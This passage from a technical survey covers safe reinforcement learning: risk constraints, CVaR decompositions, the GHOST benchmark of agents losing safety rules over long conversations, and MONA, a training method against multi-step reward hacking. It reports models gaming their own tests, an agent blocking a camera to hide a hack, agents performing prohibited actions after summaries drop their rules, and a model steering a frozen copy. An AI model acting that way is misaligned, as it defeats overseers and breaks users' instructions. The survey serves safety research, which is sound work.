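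For any discount factor β between 0 and 1, the best achievable value is provably above zero in exactly those states from which safe arrival is possible. At β = 0.99, a state 500 steps from safety has a value of only 0.0066, but this is still higher than the value of exactly 0 for a state from which safe arrival is impossible. Discounting also makes the agent choose the quickest safe route.

The proof assumes there is no randomness. Suppose one route has a 90% probability of reaching safety in 10 steps and another is certain to reach it in 100. At β = 0.99 the risky route is worth 0.81 and the certain one 0.37, so the agent chooses the risky route. A trained agent also has to estimate these values, and if its estimates are off by 0.01, it can't distinguish 0.0066 from 0.

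Yun and colleagues' safety guarantee doesn't depend on such estimates. Like the shield of Banerjee and colleagues, their filter simulates the backup policy and restricts the agent to actions that keep a safe return available. If the system starts in a state where the backup works, it stays safe as long as the model is exact and the controller acts often enough. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained quadrotor, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%.

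Safe arrival must also be the only term in the objective. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a deterministic problem with running costs, in which an agent starts at one end of a row of six cells and the goal is at the other. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there is no further cost after that. Staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the agent should go to the goal. With a discount factor below about 0.92, staying forever has a lower discounted cost than the journey, so the agent never leaves.

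### Rules that language-model agents overlook

Language-model agents often receive their limits as instructions in a conversation and may have to obey them long afterwards. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still follow such instructions after a long, harmless interruption. GHOST stands for "Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns".

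In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete a data file but back it up first. The next 84 messages are about Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup. The agent has working tools for both actions, and a program checks what it actually does.

The benchmark has 103 scenarios, covering email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each has four versions: the history is short or long, and the final request either repeats the rule or omits it. The long histories contain about 6,000 tokens. Shen and colleagues ran every version five times on each of seven models. They count a GHOST event when an agent completes the task safely after a long history with the rule repeated, but unsafely when the rule appears only in the earlier conversation.

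The middle columns show how often each model completed the task while breaking the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated | GHOST rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
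| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.5 failed when a long history was combined with an unrepeated rule, but neither caused trouble alone. The short-history column also makes it unlikely that the model took the shorter request as permission to skip the backup. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's GHOST rate is 6.4% to 17.1%. All the rules require one action to come before another, so the rate for other kinds of rule could be quite different.

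In these tests the rule was still in the conversation. Longer-running agents often summarise their history to save space, and the summary can leave the rule out. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that agents from seven model families refused a prohibited action while the rule was in view, then carried it out after such a summary. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested ten ways of shortening an agent's instructions and found that ordinary summarisers drop safety rules at the same rate as the surrounding text.

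Shen and colleagues also proved when a violation becomes certain in the long run. Let hₖ be the chance that the agent breaks the rule at its k-th opportunity, given everything that has happened and that it has kept the rule so far. Suppose hₖ is always at least some fixed number εₖ. The chance of no violation in n opportunities is then at most

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ e^−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ).

If the sum of the εₖ grows without limit, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the agent will eventually break the rule with probability 1. The opportunities need not be independent. With a constant lower bound ε, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. This is the same calculation that gave 63% from 0.1% per step.

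An agent won't necessarily break a rule eventually just because its hazard, the chance of breaking the rule at each opportunity if it hasn't already, stays above zero. If the hazard starts at ½ and halves each time, the hazards sum to 1 and the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. But the hazard has to fall quickly. If it is 1/(k+1) at the k-th opportunity, it also shrinks towards zero, yet the chance of not having broken the rule after n opportunities is 1/(n+1), which is 1% after 99.

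The experiment doesn't show that the theorem's condition holds for GPT-5.5. The 11.5% violation rate is an average over scenarios, and the model might fail repeatedly in some and never in others. If every opportunity carried that risk, the chance of at least one violation in ten opportunities would be about 71%.

Keeping the rule outside the conversation can lower the hazard. Shen and colleagues' defence stores each rule when the user states it, adds it back to later requests where it applies, and checks every proposed action before it takes effect. Unsafe completions by GPT-5.5 fell from 12.4% to none in 515 runs, while safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. On Qwen3.5-4B, the defence cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 1.9%, whereas a reminder in the prompt cut them only to 28.0%. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot arm, with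 tools that store the obstacle's position outside the conversation and verify the route before the arm moves.

Even a perfect score does not rule out accumulated risk. If the 515 runs were independent, observing no violations would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, an agent would more likely than not break a rule within about 120 opportunities.

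## Risk limits that are reassessed along the way

An agent that only maximises reward with a constant discount factor γ keeps to its plan. Adding a risk limit can change this, because a plan that satisfied the limit at the start may violate it when the agent checks again at a later step.

### Squander or save

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, illustrate the problem with a lottery. A person has a 0.1 chance of winning, and after the draw either squanders or saves their money. The person wants the chance of bankruptcy to be at most 0.3.

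| Draw | Choice | Enjoyment | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1.00 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Loss | Squander | 20 | 0.40 |
| Loss | Save | 10 | 0.20 |

Before the draw, the person can choose among four plans.

| After a win | After a loss | Expected enjoyment | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squander | Squander | 23 | 0.460 |
| Save | Squander | 21 | 0.365 |
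| Squander | Save | 14 | 0.280 |
| Save | Save | 12 | 0.185 |

The best plan within the limit is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and its expected enjoyment is 14, or a cost of −14 in Chow and Pavone's notation. But a person who wins and then reapplies the 0.3 limit has to save, because squandering leads to certain bankruptcy. Someone who reapplies the limit after every draw therefore always saves, and averages 12 in enjoyment.

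Discounting does not cause this reversal. All the enjoyment arrives on the same step, so any constant γ would multiply every figure by the same factor.

Choosing at random doesn't remove the inconsistency either. The best random plan always saves after a win and squanders with probability 0.64 after a loss, which uses the whole risk limit of 0.3 and averages 17.75. It squanders only after a loss because each percentage point of bankruptcy risk adds 0.5 points of enjoyment there, compared with 0.21 after a win. But after a loss the plan's risk of bankruptcy is 0.33, so applying the 0.3 limit again at that point rules it out too.

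### Carrying the remaining budget

The agent can avoid the reversal by remembering how much risk its plan has allotted to the situation it is in. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, make this risk budget part of the state. Let V(s, b) be the best expected reward from state s with budget b. At each step, the program chooses an action and also a budget b′(s′) for every state that might come next:

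V(s, b) = max over a and b′ of { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′(s′)) }

subject to c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b′(s′) ≤ b.

Here c(s, a) is the cost of the current step. The budgets for the next states may differ, as long as their average plus the current cost stays within b.

In the lottery, a winner needs a budget of 1 to squander and 0.05 to save, while a loser needs 0.4 to squander and 0.2 to save. Before the draw, 0.1 times the winner's budget plus 0.9 times the loser's may not exceed 0.3. Giving the winner a budget of 1 and the loser a budget of 0.2 uses 0.28 of that limit and yields the 14 points. A winner who replans with a budget of 1 still squanders, so the plan is now time-consistent.

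Chow and Pavone instead report an optimum of −12 and conclude that the person should always save. They overlook the pair of budgets 1 and 0.2 in their minimisation, although they identify squandering after a win as the best initial plan. Their method is sound, but it achieves consistency by letting the winner squander.

They also give a formula for updating the budget. The new budget is the old one plus the plan's risk from the new state minus its risk from the old state. The budget becomes 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02 after a win and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.28 = 0.22 after a loss, and the average weighted by probability is 0.3. The formula uses the risks of the optimal plan, so an agent can use it to follow that plan but not to find it. Finding the plan can take a lot of computation, because the budget is continuous and a step with a thousand possible next states requires a thousand budgets.

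A fixed penalty on risk is a simpler way to stay consistent. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) proves a result for constrained MDPs with long-run average rewards. If a penalty weight and a policy meet the standard optimality conditions at the start, the same weight satisfies the Bellman equation in every state the policy can reach. In the lottery, that weight is 50 points per unit of bankruptcy risk. After subtracting the penalty, saving after a win is worth 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 points and squandering is worth 0. After a loss, both choices are worth 0, so the person has no reason to abandon the random plan.

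An agent that keeps the weight from its training therefore stays consistent, whereas one that readjusts the weight after the draw to get back to the 0.3 limit does not. However, some plans can't be reached with any single weight. The 14-point plan is one of them, because it squanders after a win, which is best only at weights below about 21, and saves after a loss, which is best only at weights above 50.

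### Ruin excused by what didn't happen

The 14-point plan bankrupts every winner and satisfies the limit only because winners are rare. Haviv's 1996 paper *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which inspired the lottery, objected to limits of this kind because they let outcomes that can no longer occur affect the agent's choice.

In Haviv's own example, by contrast, the limit makes the agent too cautious. As Chong and colleagues describe it, a process has an even chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, the agent chooses between route A, which pays $10 per step, and route B, which pays $20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. Choosing B would make it (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so the agent has to choose A. Yet by the time the agent chooses, it has already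 avoided the bad region, and B's 10% is within the limit.

Chong and colleagues reply that Bellman's principle still holds, because the later problem has a different constraint. The chance of entering the bad region has used up 7.5 percentage points of the limit. That leaves a limit of 5% for the choice between A and B, under which A is optimal.

They accept that this answer would probably not satisfy Haviv, and they devised the first version of the lottery to show why. If the person saves after a loss, a win with probability p leaves a budget of 0.2 + 0.1/p. The budget grows as a win becomes less likely, from 1.2 when p is 0.1 to 10.2 when p is 0.01. A probability can't exceed 1, so a budget above 1 imposes no limit.

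Haviv proposed requiring every run to satisfy the limit, apart from runs with zero probability. This stops winners from squandering, but it makes Haviv's example impossible to solve, since half the runs enter the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what a decision can affect. The 12.5% limit would then apply to routes A and B but not to the unavoidable region, and the agent could choose B. However, the overall share of time in bad states would then be 15%, which exceeds the original limit.

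The right choice depends on what the limit is for. A city that caps the yearly number of accidents across a fleet of delivery robots cares about the total, so it makes sense for bad luck in one place to tighten the limit elsewhere. But a promise to each customer is broken if a lottery winner goes bankrupt, even if most other customers lost the lottery and saved their money. A designer who wants to protect individuals should therefore limit the risk separately in each situation where the agent has a choice.

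### Limits on variance and on the worst cases

Average cost is only one measure of risk. Designers may also limit how much the total cost varies or how bad the worst cases are, and either limit can produce odd plans.

Chow and Pavone give an example with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent then has two plans:

| Plan | Total after a first cost of 0 | Total after a first cost of 10 | Average | Variance |
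|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 10 on the second step | 10 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| Pay 20 if the first step was free, otherwise 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the variance has to stay below 25, the agent picks the plan whose total cost is always 20. After a lucky first step, it deliberately incurs 10 more in cost than it needs to, so that the total is the same as after an unlucky one.

Variance treats unexpectedly low costs as risk. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called average value at risk (AVaR), avoids this by averaging only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. But a limit on CVaR can rule out a plan that would be acceptable in every situation it could lead to. The numbers below are made up but follow the structure of another example from Chow and Pavone. The first step leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the agent requires the average of the worst two-thirds of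 costs to be at most 0, where negative costs are gains.

| Viewpoint | Equally likely costs | Average of the worst two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 10, −12, −12 | −1 |
| State B | 20, −22, −22 | −1 |
| Before the first step | 20, 10, −12, −12, −22, −22 | 1.5 |

The agent rejects the plan at the start, even though it would accept the plan after reaching either state. The worst four outcomes overall include all three from A but only one from B, the loss of 20, so the evaluation at the start leaves out B's gains.

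A CVaR objective can also make an agent change its plan partway through. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) describes an agent that moves up or down twice and minimises the average of its worst 10% of costs. At the start, the best plan is to move up and then down. The worst 10% of that plan's outcomes consists of a 1% chance of costing 2 and a 9% chance of gaining 1, so its CVaR is (0.01 × 2 − 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = −0.7. Moving up twice has a CVaR of 0.

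After the first move, the agent may land in a state where the bad outcome is much more likely. There, moving down has a CVaR of 2 and moving up has a CVaR of 0, so the agent abandons its plan and moves up. Its choice changes because the cost of 2 makes up all of the worst cases from this state, but made up only a tenth of them from the start.

### Static and dynamic risk measures

A *static* risk measure measures the risk of the whole run once, at the start. A *dynamic* one is a family of measures, one for each step, that measure the risk of what is still to come. Suppose two plans, X and Y, incur the same losses until some later step, and from then on X is at least as safe as Y in every state that could arise. A dynamic measure is time-consistent if, in every such case, it also rates X at least as safe as Y now.

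Consistency largely dictates the form of the measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate a theorem that Ruszczyński proved in 2010. It assumes that having no costs carries no risk, that raising costs never lowers the risk, and that a cost already known simply adds to the total. Under those conditions, a time-consistent measure of the costs Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_T must have the nested form

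Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{T−1}(Z_T) … )).

Each ρₜ is a one-step measure that turns the uncertain costs after step t into a single number, given what the agent knows at that step. Evaluation starts with the last step and works backwards. If every ρₜ is an ordinary average, the formula gives the expected total cost.

Using CVaR for every ρₜ removes both reversals. In the example with states A and B, the agent replaces each state with its CVaR of −1, so the risk at the start is also −1 and the agent accepts the plan. Coache and colleagues' agent calculates in advance that moving down in the later state has a risk of 2, so it plans to move up twice.

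If each one-step measure depends only on the current state, the agent can minimise the nested risk with a Bellman equation that uses ρ in place of the average. A limit on nested risk still requires a risk budget, because even a limit on a time-consistent measure can lead to reversals, as the lottery shows for expected cost. Chow and Pavone handle nested limits with the budget equation above, applying ρ to the next budgets instead of averaging them.

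### The price of consistency

Nested CVaR can be far more cautious than ordinary CVaR at the same percentage. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of developing a fault, and a faulty machine has a 10% chance of causing damage of 100 on the next step. The overall chance of damage is 1%, so ordinary CVaR, the average of the worst 10% of runs, is 10. Nested CVaR is 100, because damage makes up the worst 10% of cases after a fault, and faults make up the worst 10% of cases at the start. With six such stages in a row, the chance of damage is one in a million, but nested CVaR is still 100.

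Nested CVaR can be stricter or looser than static CVaR. In the example with A and B it is looser, giving −1 where the static measure gives 1.5. A designer who switches from static to nested CVaR therefore can't keep the old limit and expect the same level of safety.

Nested CVaR is also harder to interpret than static CVaR. A designer can estimate static CVaR at the 10% level by running the agent a thousand times and averaging the hundred worst results. Nested CVaR generally doesn't correspond to any fixed fraction of runs. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, interpret it as the charge an agent would accept now in place of uncertain future costs. That interpretation may suit a trader, who often deals in such charges, but it gives a hospital or a regulator little help in choosing a limit.

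Estimating nested risk is difficult too, because some methods need to simulate many possible next steps from every state the agent visits. Ruszczyński and Zhang use measures that need only a small sample. For one of these, the program draws N possible next states and uses the expected value of the worst one. For a coin flip with a loss of 0 or 10, two draws give a risk of 7.5, compared with an average loss of 5. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a bound on the total shortfall during learning, but it grows in proportion to N^(H−1), where H is the number of stages. With two draws, this factor is 512 for ten stages and more than 500,000 for twenty. This is a worst-case bound, so learning may be much faster in practice.

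Yu and Shen (2023), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures*, found a measure that an agent can learn with ordinary Q-learning. It takes a mixture of the average and the CVaR of each step's reward, given everything up to the step before, and then averages the result over all possible histories. CVaR at level α can be written as

CVaR(R) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − R, 0)]/α },

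where R is the reward and the best η is the cut-off between the worst cases and the rest. The agent chooses η for the next step as part of its action, and the training reward includes a penalty when the actual reward falls below it. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with a larger set of actions. On two small test problems, this risk-averse training reduced the variance of the results.

The averaging can hide delayed harm. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of breaking a part, and a broken part brings a 100-point penalty one step later. The agent knows whether the part is broken by the step before the penalty, so CVaR has no uncertainty left to measure. Yu and Shen's measure then gives a risk of 10 points, the average penalty. If the penalty came immediately, CVaR at 10% would give 100. A designer using this measure for slow-developing harm should apply the penalty when the harm becomes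 unavoidable rather than when it appears.

### A risk horizon that moves

Even a time-consistent measure can lead to changes of plan if the agent applies it over a rolling horizon. Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, give the Basel II banking rules as a practical example. Regulators calculate market risk over the next ten days, and credit and operational risk over the next year. As with Lattimore and Hutter's rolling window, each new calculation includes a day that the previous one left out, so the nested formula doesn't connect the two calculations.

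An equilibrium policy would be little help here. To predict tomorrow's decision, an investor has to look ahead to the end of tomorrow's horizon, and predicting each later decision requires looking one day further. The investor would end up planning over the distant future, which the short horizon was meant to avoid.

Cohen and Elliott therefore propose a weaker requirement, which allows the agent to change its plan. They call decisions *dependable* if the policy the agent ends up following is, by today's standards, at least as good as the one it chose today. They prove that decisions in their investment model are dependable under certain assumptions about the available policies. Lattimore and Hutter's agent that never collects its reward fails this test, because its first plan would have earned something.

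### A CVaR method that returns the wrong policy

Many designers will still prefer static CVaR because it is easier to interpret. To optimise it by working backwards, a program must track something besides the ordinary state. One popular method, which Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, tracks a *risk level*, the fraction of worst cases that count from the current state onward.

The method builds on a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy. If the first step leads to state s with probability p(s), then for rewards

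CVaR_α = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) × CVaR of the return from s at level αζ(s)/p(s).

Here ζ(s) is the share of the worst cases that pass through s. The shares add up to 1, and none may be so large that a state's risk level exceeds 1. In the example with states A and B, three-quarters of the worst cases pass through A. Its risk level is (2/3) × (3/4)/(1/2) = 1, so all outcomes that pass through A are among the worst cases. B's risk level is 1/3.

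Chow's method also chooses the best action in each state at every risk level. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a program can cover them with a grid. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method may not find the optimal policy, however fine the grid. Researchers had believed that a fine enough grid would be sufficient. The method can fail because its equation swaps the order of two operations. The correct calculation fixes a policy and then finds its worst cases, whereas the method lets the action vary with each possible division of the worst cases and then takes the minimum.

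For example, suppose an agent flips a coin and gets 10 points for heads. After tails, it has three options. Its objective is to maximise the average score over the worst half of runs.

| Option after tails | Reward | Average of the worst half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 for certain | 6.00 |
| Gamble | 0 or 20 with equal probability | 5.00 |
| Mixed | 5 (75%) or 20 (25%) | 6.25 |

In the worst half of runs under the mixed option, three-quarters earn 5 and the rest earn 10, for an average of 6.25. This is the best option, but the method never selects it. After tails, the safe option has the highest CVaR at risk levels below about 0.71 and the gamble has the highest above that, so the method returns one of those two. It calculates a value of 7.14, which is more than any policy can achieve.

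Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain what goes wrong. The method's value for a policy is never too low, and it is correct exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point in every possible run so that three conditions hold:

- The levels match the weight that each run has in the policy's true worst cases.
- The average of the next levels equals the present level.
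- The policy, given those levels, chooses the actions that it actually took.

In the coin example, these conditions conflict because each action produces a risk level at which the policy chooses the other action. If the agent takes the safe option, the worst half consists of all the tails runs, so the risk level after tails is 1, and at that level the policy chooses the gamble. If the agent gambles, only half the tails runs are in the worst half, so the level is 0.5, and the policy chooses the safe option.

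Godbout and Durand found the same conflict in the counterexample from Hau and colleagues. The policy picks the second action because the calculated risk level is 0.5. But all of its true worst cases pass through the state where it chooses, so the level there should be 1. At that level, the policy picks the first action. A policy that ignores the risk level can't have this conflict, which is why the formula works for evaluating such policies.

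Godbout and Durand also proved that a better algorithm couldn't fully fix the approach. It was appealing partly because a single policy, with the risk level as an input, would be optimal for every degree of caution. In the same counterexample, agents that start at risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. No single policy of this kind can therefore be optimal for all three, so they recommend training a separate policy for each degree of caution.

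Hau and colleagues point out that the error affects several later algorithms and applications, including motion planning for automated vehicles. It doesn't affect methods that track the reward accumulated so far, which apply the formula with η to the return of the whole run. For a fixed η, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below η, which is an ordinary problem once the state includes the running total. The designer then chooses the η that gives the highest CVaR. In the coin example, the best η is 10. The mixed option has an expected shortfall of 0.5 × 0.75 × 5 = 1.875, so its CVaR is correctly calculated as 10 − 1.875/0.5 = 6.25.

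The running total has no natural bounds, so it is harder to cover with a grid than a risk level. The agent must also keep the η it started with. If it chooses a new η after each step, it is again optimising static CVaR from its current state and can abandon its plan, as Coache and colleagues' agent did.

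## Short-sighted training as a safeguard

An agent that ignores later rewards runs its battery flat, but it has no reason to set up a harmful trick whose reward comes later. Some safety researchers therefore propose making agents myopic on purpose and supplying the foresight from outside. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea furthest in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

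### Hacks that take more than one step

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would reject on understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

- **Single-step reward hacking.** The agent takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is an example.
- **Multi-step reward hacking.** The agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and gets a high return. At least two of the steps were necessary for that return, and neither was enough alone.

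Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A sloppy program fails good tests, and weak tests earn nothing extra by themselves, but a sloppy program checked only by weak tests earns full marks.

Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch. An early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long run can reach situations that the overseer (the person or system providing the reward) doesn't understand. Developers normally respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, but they can only do that if they notice the hack. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even when the overseer can't detect them.

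### One step of optimisation plus a forecast

At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(sₜ, a) + E[γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …].

Setting γ = 0 leaves only the first term. A MONA agent maximises

r_I(sₜ, a) + r_A(sₜ, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. One point of approval for recharging would outweigh the 0.75 points that the myopic can-collecting robot expects from searching on a low battery, so it would recharge without counting any later reward.

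Approval serves the same purpose as the terminal value in a short-horizon planner. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the expected return from the next state under the best policy, MONA finds a policy with the highest possible return. But if the reward is flawed, that policy may be the hack. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer leaving the hack's returns out of their forecasts. An overseer who would never exploit weak tests expects no future benefit from them, and so gives no approval for them.

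They also compare MONA with imitating an expert. If approval equals the return the expert would earn from then on, the MONA agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's from every state. This is because the agent picks the best action assuming the expert takes over afterwards, and it can always choose the expert's own action.

### What the theorem on incentives rules out

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what. Some quantities in the diagram are utilities, which a decision should maximise. An agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could gain utility by controlling that quantity. For a single decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the quantity, to a utility.

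1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility for the present action. The action affects the state that follows, that state affects the next one, and each state affects its own reward. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards.
2. In MONA, the only utilities for an action are its immediate reward and its approval. No chain leads from a later state or reward back to either of them.
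3. A MONA agent therefore has a control incentive over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but over nothing later.

In the coding example, weak tests still make it easier for the program to score well, but that score no longer counts towards the reward for choosing the tests.

The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within one step, since approval is one of its utilities. The proof also assumes no arrow from later states to approval. If the overseer waits to see the outcome, the action affects approval through that outcome, and the incentive returns. The theorem covers only what training rewards, and a trained policy may do things that training never rewarded.

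### Tests that are too easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues ran the coding example with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. A second copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention coverage. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of this reward.

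The experimenters kept 500 of the dataset's 1,149 problems for evaluation. Gemini already solved such problems well, so they left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer. They trained each method with ten random seeds and the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later score.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward heavily. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times on an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it wrote programs that always returned a constant. On the sorting problem, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on separate tests that neither agent had written.

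Assumed numbers show where the difference comes from:

| Tests | Weighted rating | Program's score | Total that ordinary training credits | Total that MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Feeble | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

MONA favours thorough tests here only because the rater scores them slightly higher. If the rater scored thorough and weak tests equally, training would give the agent no reason to prefer either, and it would probably keep its earlier habits. A strict check of correctness could even favour weak tests, because a simple test is easier to get right.

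In an interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pressed Lindner, one of MONA's developers, on this point. Lindner thought the rater probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, although nobody had asked it to, and said the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He considered the bias realistic, since a human rater would also find ten identical tests odd. The experiment therefore supports MONA when the overseer mildly dislikes the preparation for a hack, but doesn't show what happens when the overseer is indifferent to it.

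Another two-step experiment with a language model showed the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA. An environment where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions showed no contrast. The experimenters expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents tried colluding, then went back to competing.

### Blocking the camera

To study longer runs, Farquhar and colleagues used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and the run ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The point for the second box would offset 100 extra steps, so the hack earns more reward whenever the agent can complete it within the run.

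The experimenters calculated approval using the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. That policy would gain nothing from a blocked camera, so the agent gets no approval for blocking it.

They first calculated the best behaviour exactly for every optimisation horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and eventually from all of them. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent stayed safe at longer horizons. In practice, a designer won't know how long the shortest hack is.

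Adding random noise to the approval made the one-step agent worse at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon compensated for this. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly five to fifteen steps still gave the intended behaviour. He acknowledged that random noise is a mild test, because it doesn't consistently favour preparing for a hack. A human overseer's errors may be more systematic.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task, ten times with each method. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from their released data and then tried a more realistic form of approval. Heath trained two classifiers, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

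| Training | Blocks the camera and hacks | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from the ideal policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published result but aren't an independent replication. The last row provides little evidence about safety because the agent barely learned the task. It trained for 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Its average return was −0.36, close to the −0.5 an agent gets for doing nothing for 50 steps. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most settings also had only one training run.

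Another of the original experiments gives better evidence that MONA changes the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced it with the intended behaviour. MONA can also make an agent less likely to discover a hack, but that can't explain this result, because the agent already used the hack when training began.

### When approval depends on results

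An overseer who forecasts usefulness has to get the forecast from somewhere. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, which they rank roughly from safest to least safe:

| Approval depends on | Multi-step hacks that it can reward |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Very few, but the overseer must be able to complete the plan |
| The overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness if the agent carries on | Those whose preparation looks useful to the overseer |
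| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Those that the forecaster foresees but doesn't report as hacks |
| A trial in which the overseer finishes the task | Those that the overseer might complete without realising it |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Those that work in the simulator |
| The real outcome | All those that ordinary training rewards |

In the coding experiment, approval came from the overseer's forecast. In their other two-step experiment with a language model, Farquhar and colleagues also tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as the approval for that step. Multi-step hacking returned, even though the agent still optimised only one step at a time, because the agent learned to word its first step in a way that steered the frozen copy.

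Even without running a trial, an overseer can base approval on the outcomes they predict. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this objection in 2020 with the example of an AI system that writes a book. After reading the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner concedes that the best policy under myopic training could behave this way, but thinks that training is unlikely to find it, because the system would need to find openings that both please the overseer now and prepare the hack.

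Filan narrows the dangerous case to an overseer who correctly forecasts a good-looking result but not how the agent will get it. For example, an overseer might see that a new company structure will bring in profits but miss the shady dealing behind them. An overseer who doesn't foresee the hack at all gives no credit for preparing it, and one who foresees and understands it disapproves. Lindner expects the dangerous case to be rare when a person thinks a plan through, but accepts that a prediction market could fail this way. The disagreement is therefore about how people judge actions. Approval has many of the same faults as an outcome reward if people mostly picture the result and score it, and fewer if they ask whether the action itself makes sense.

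### Hacks that fit into one step

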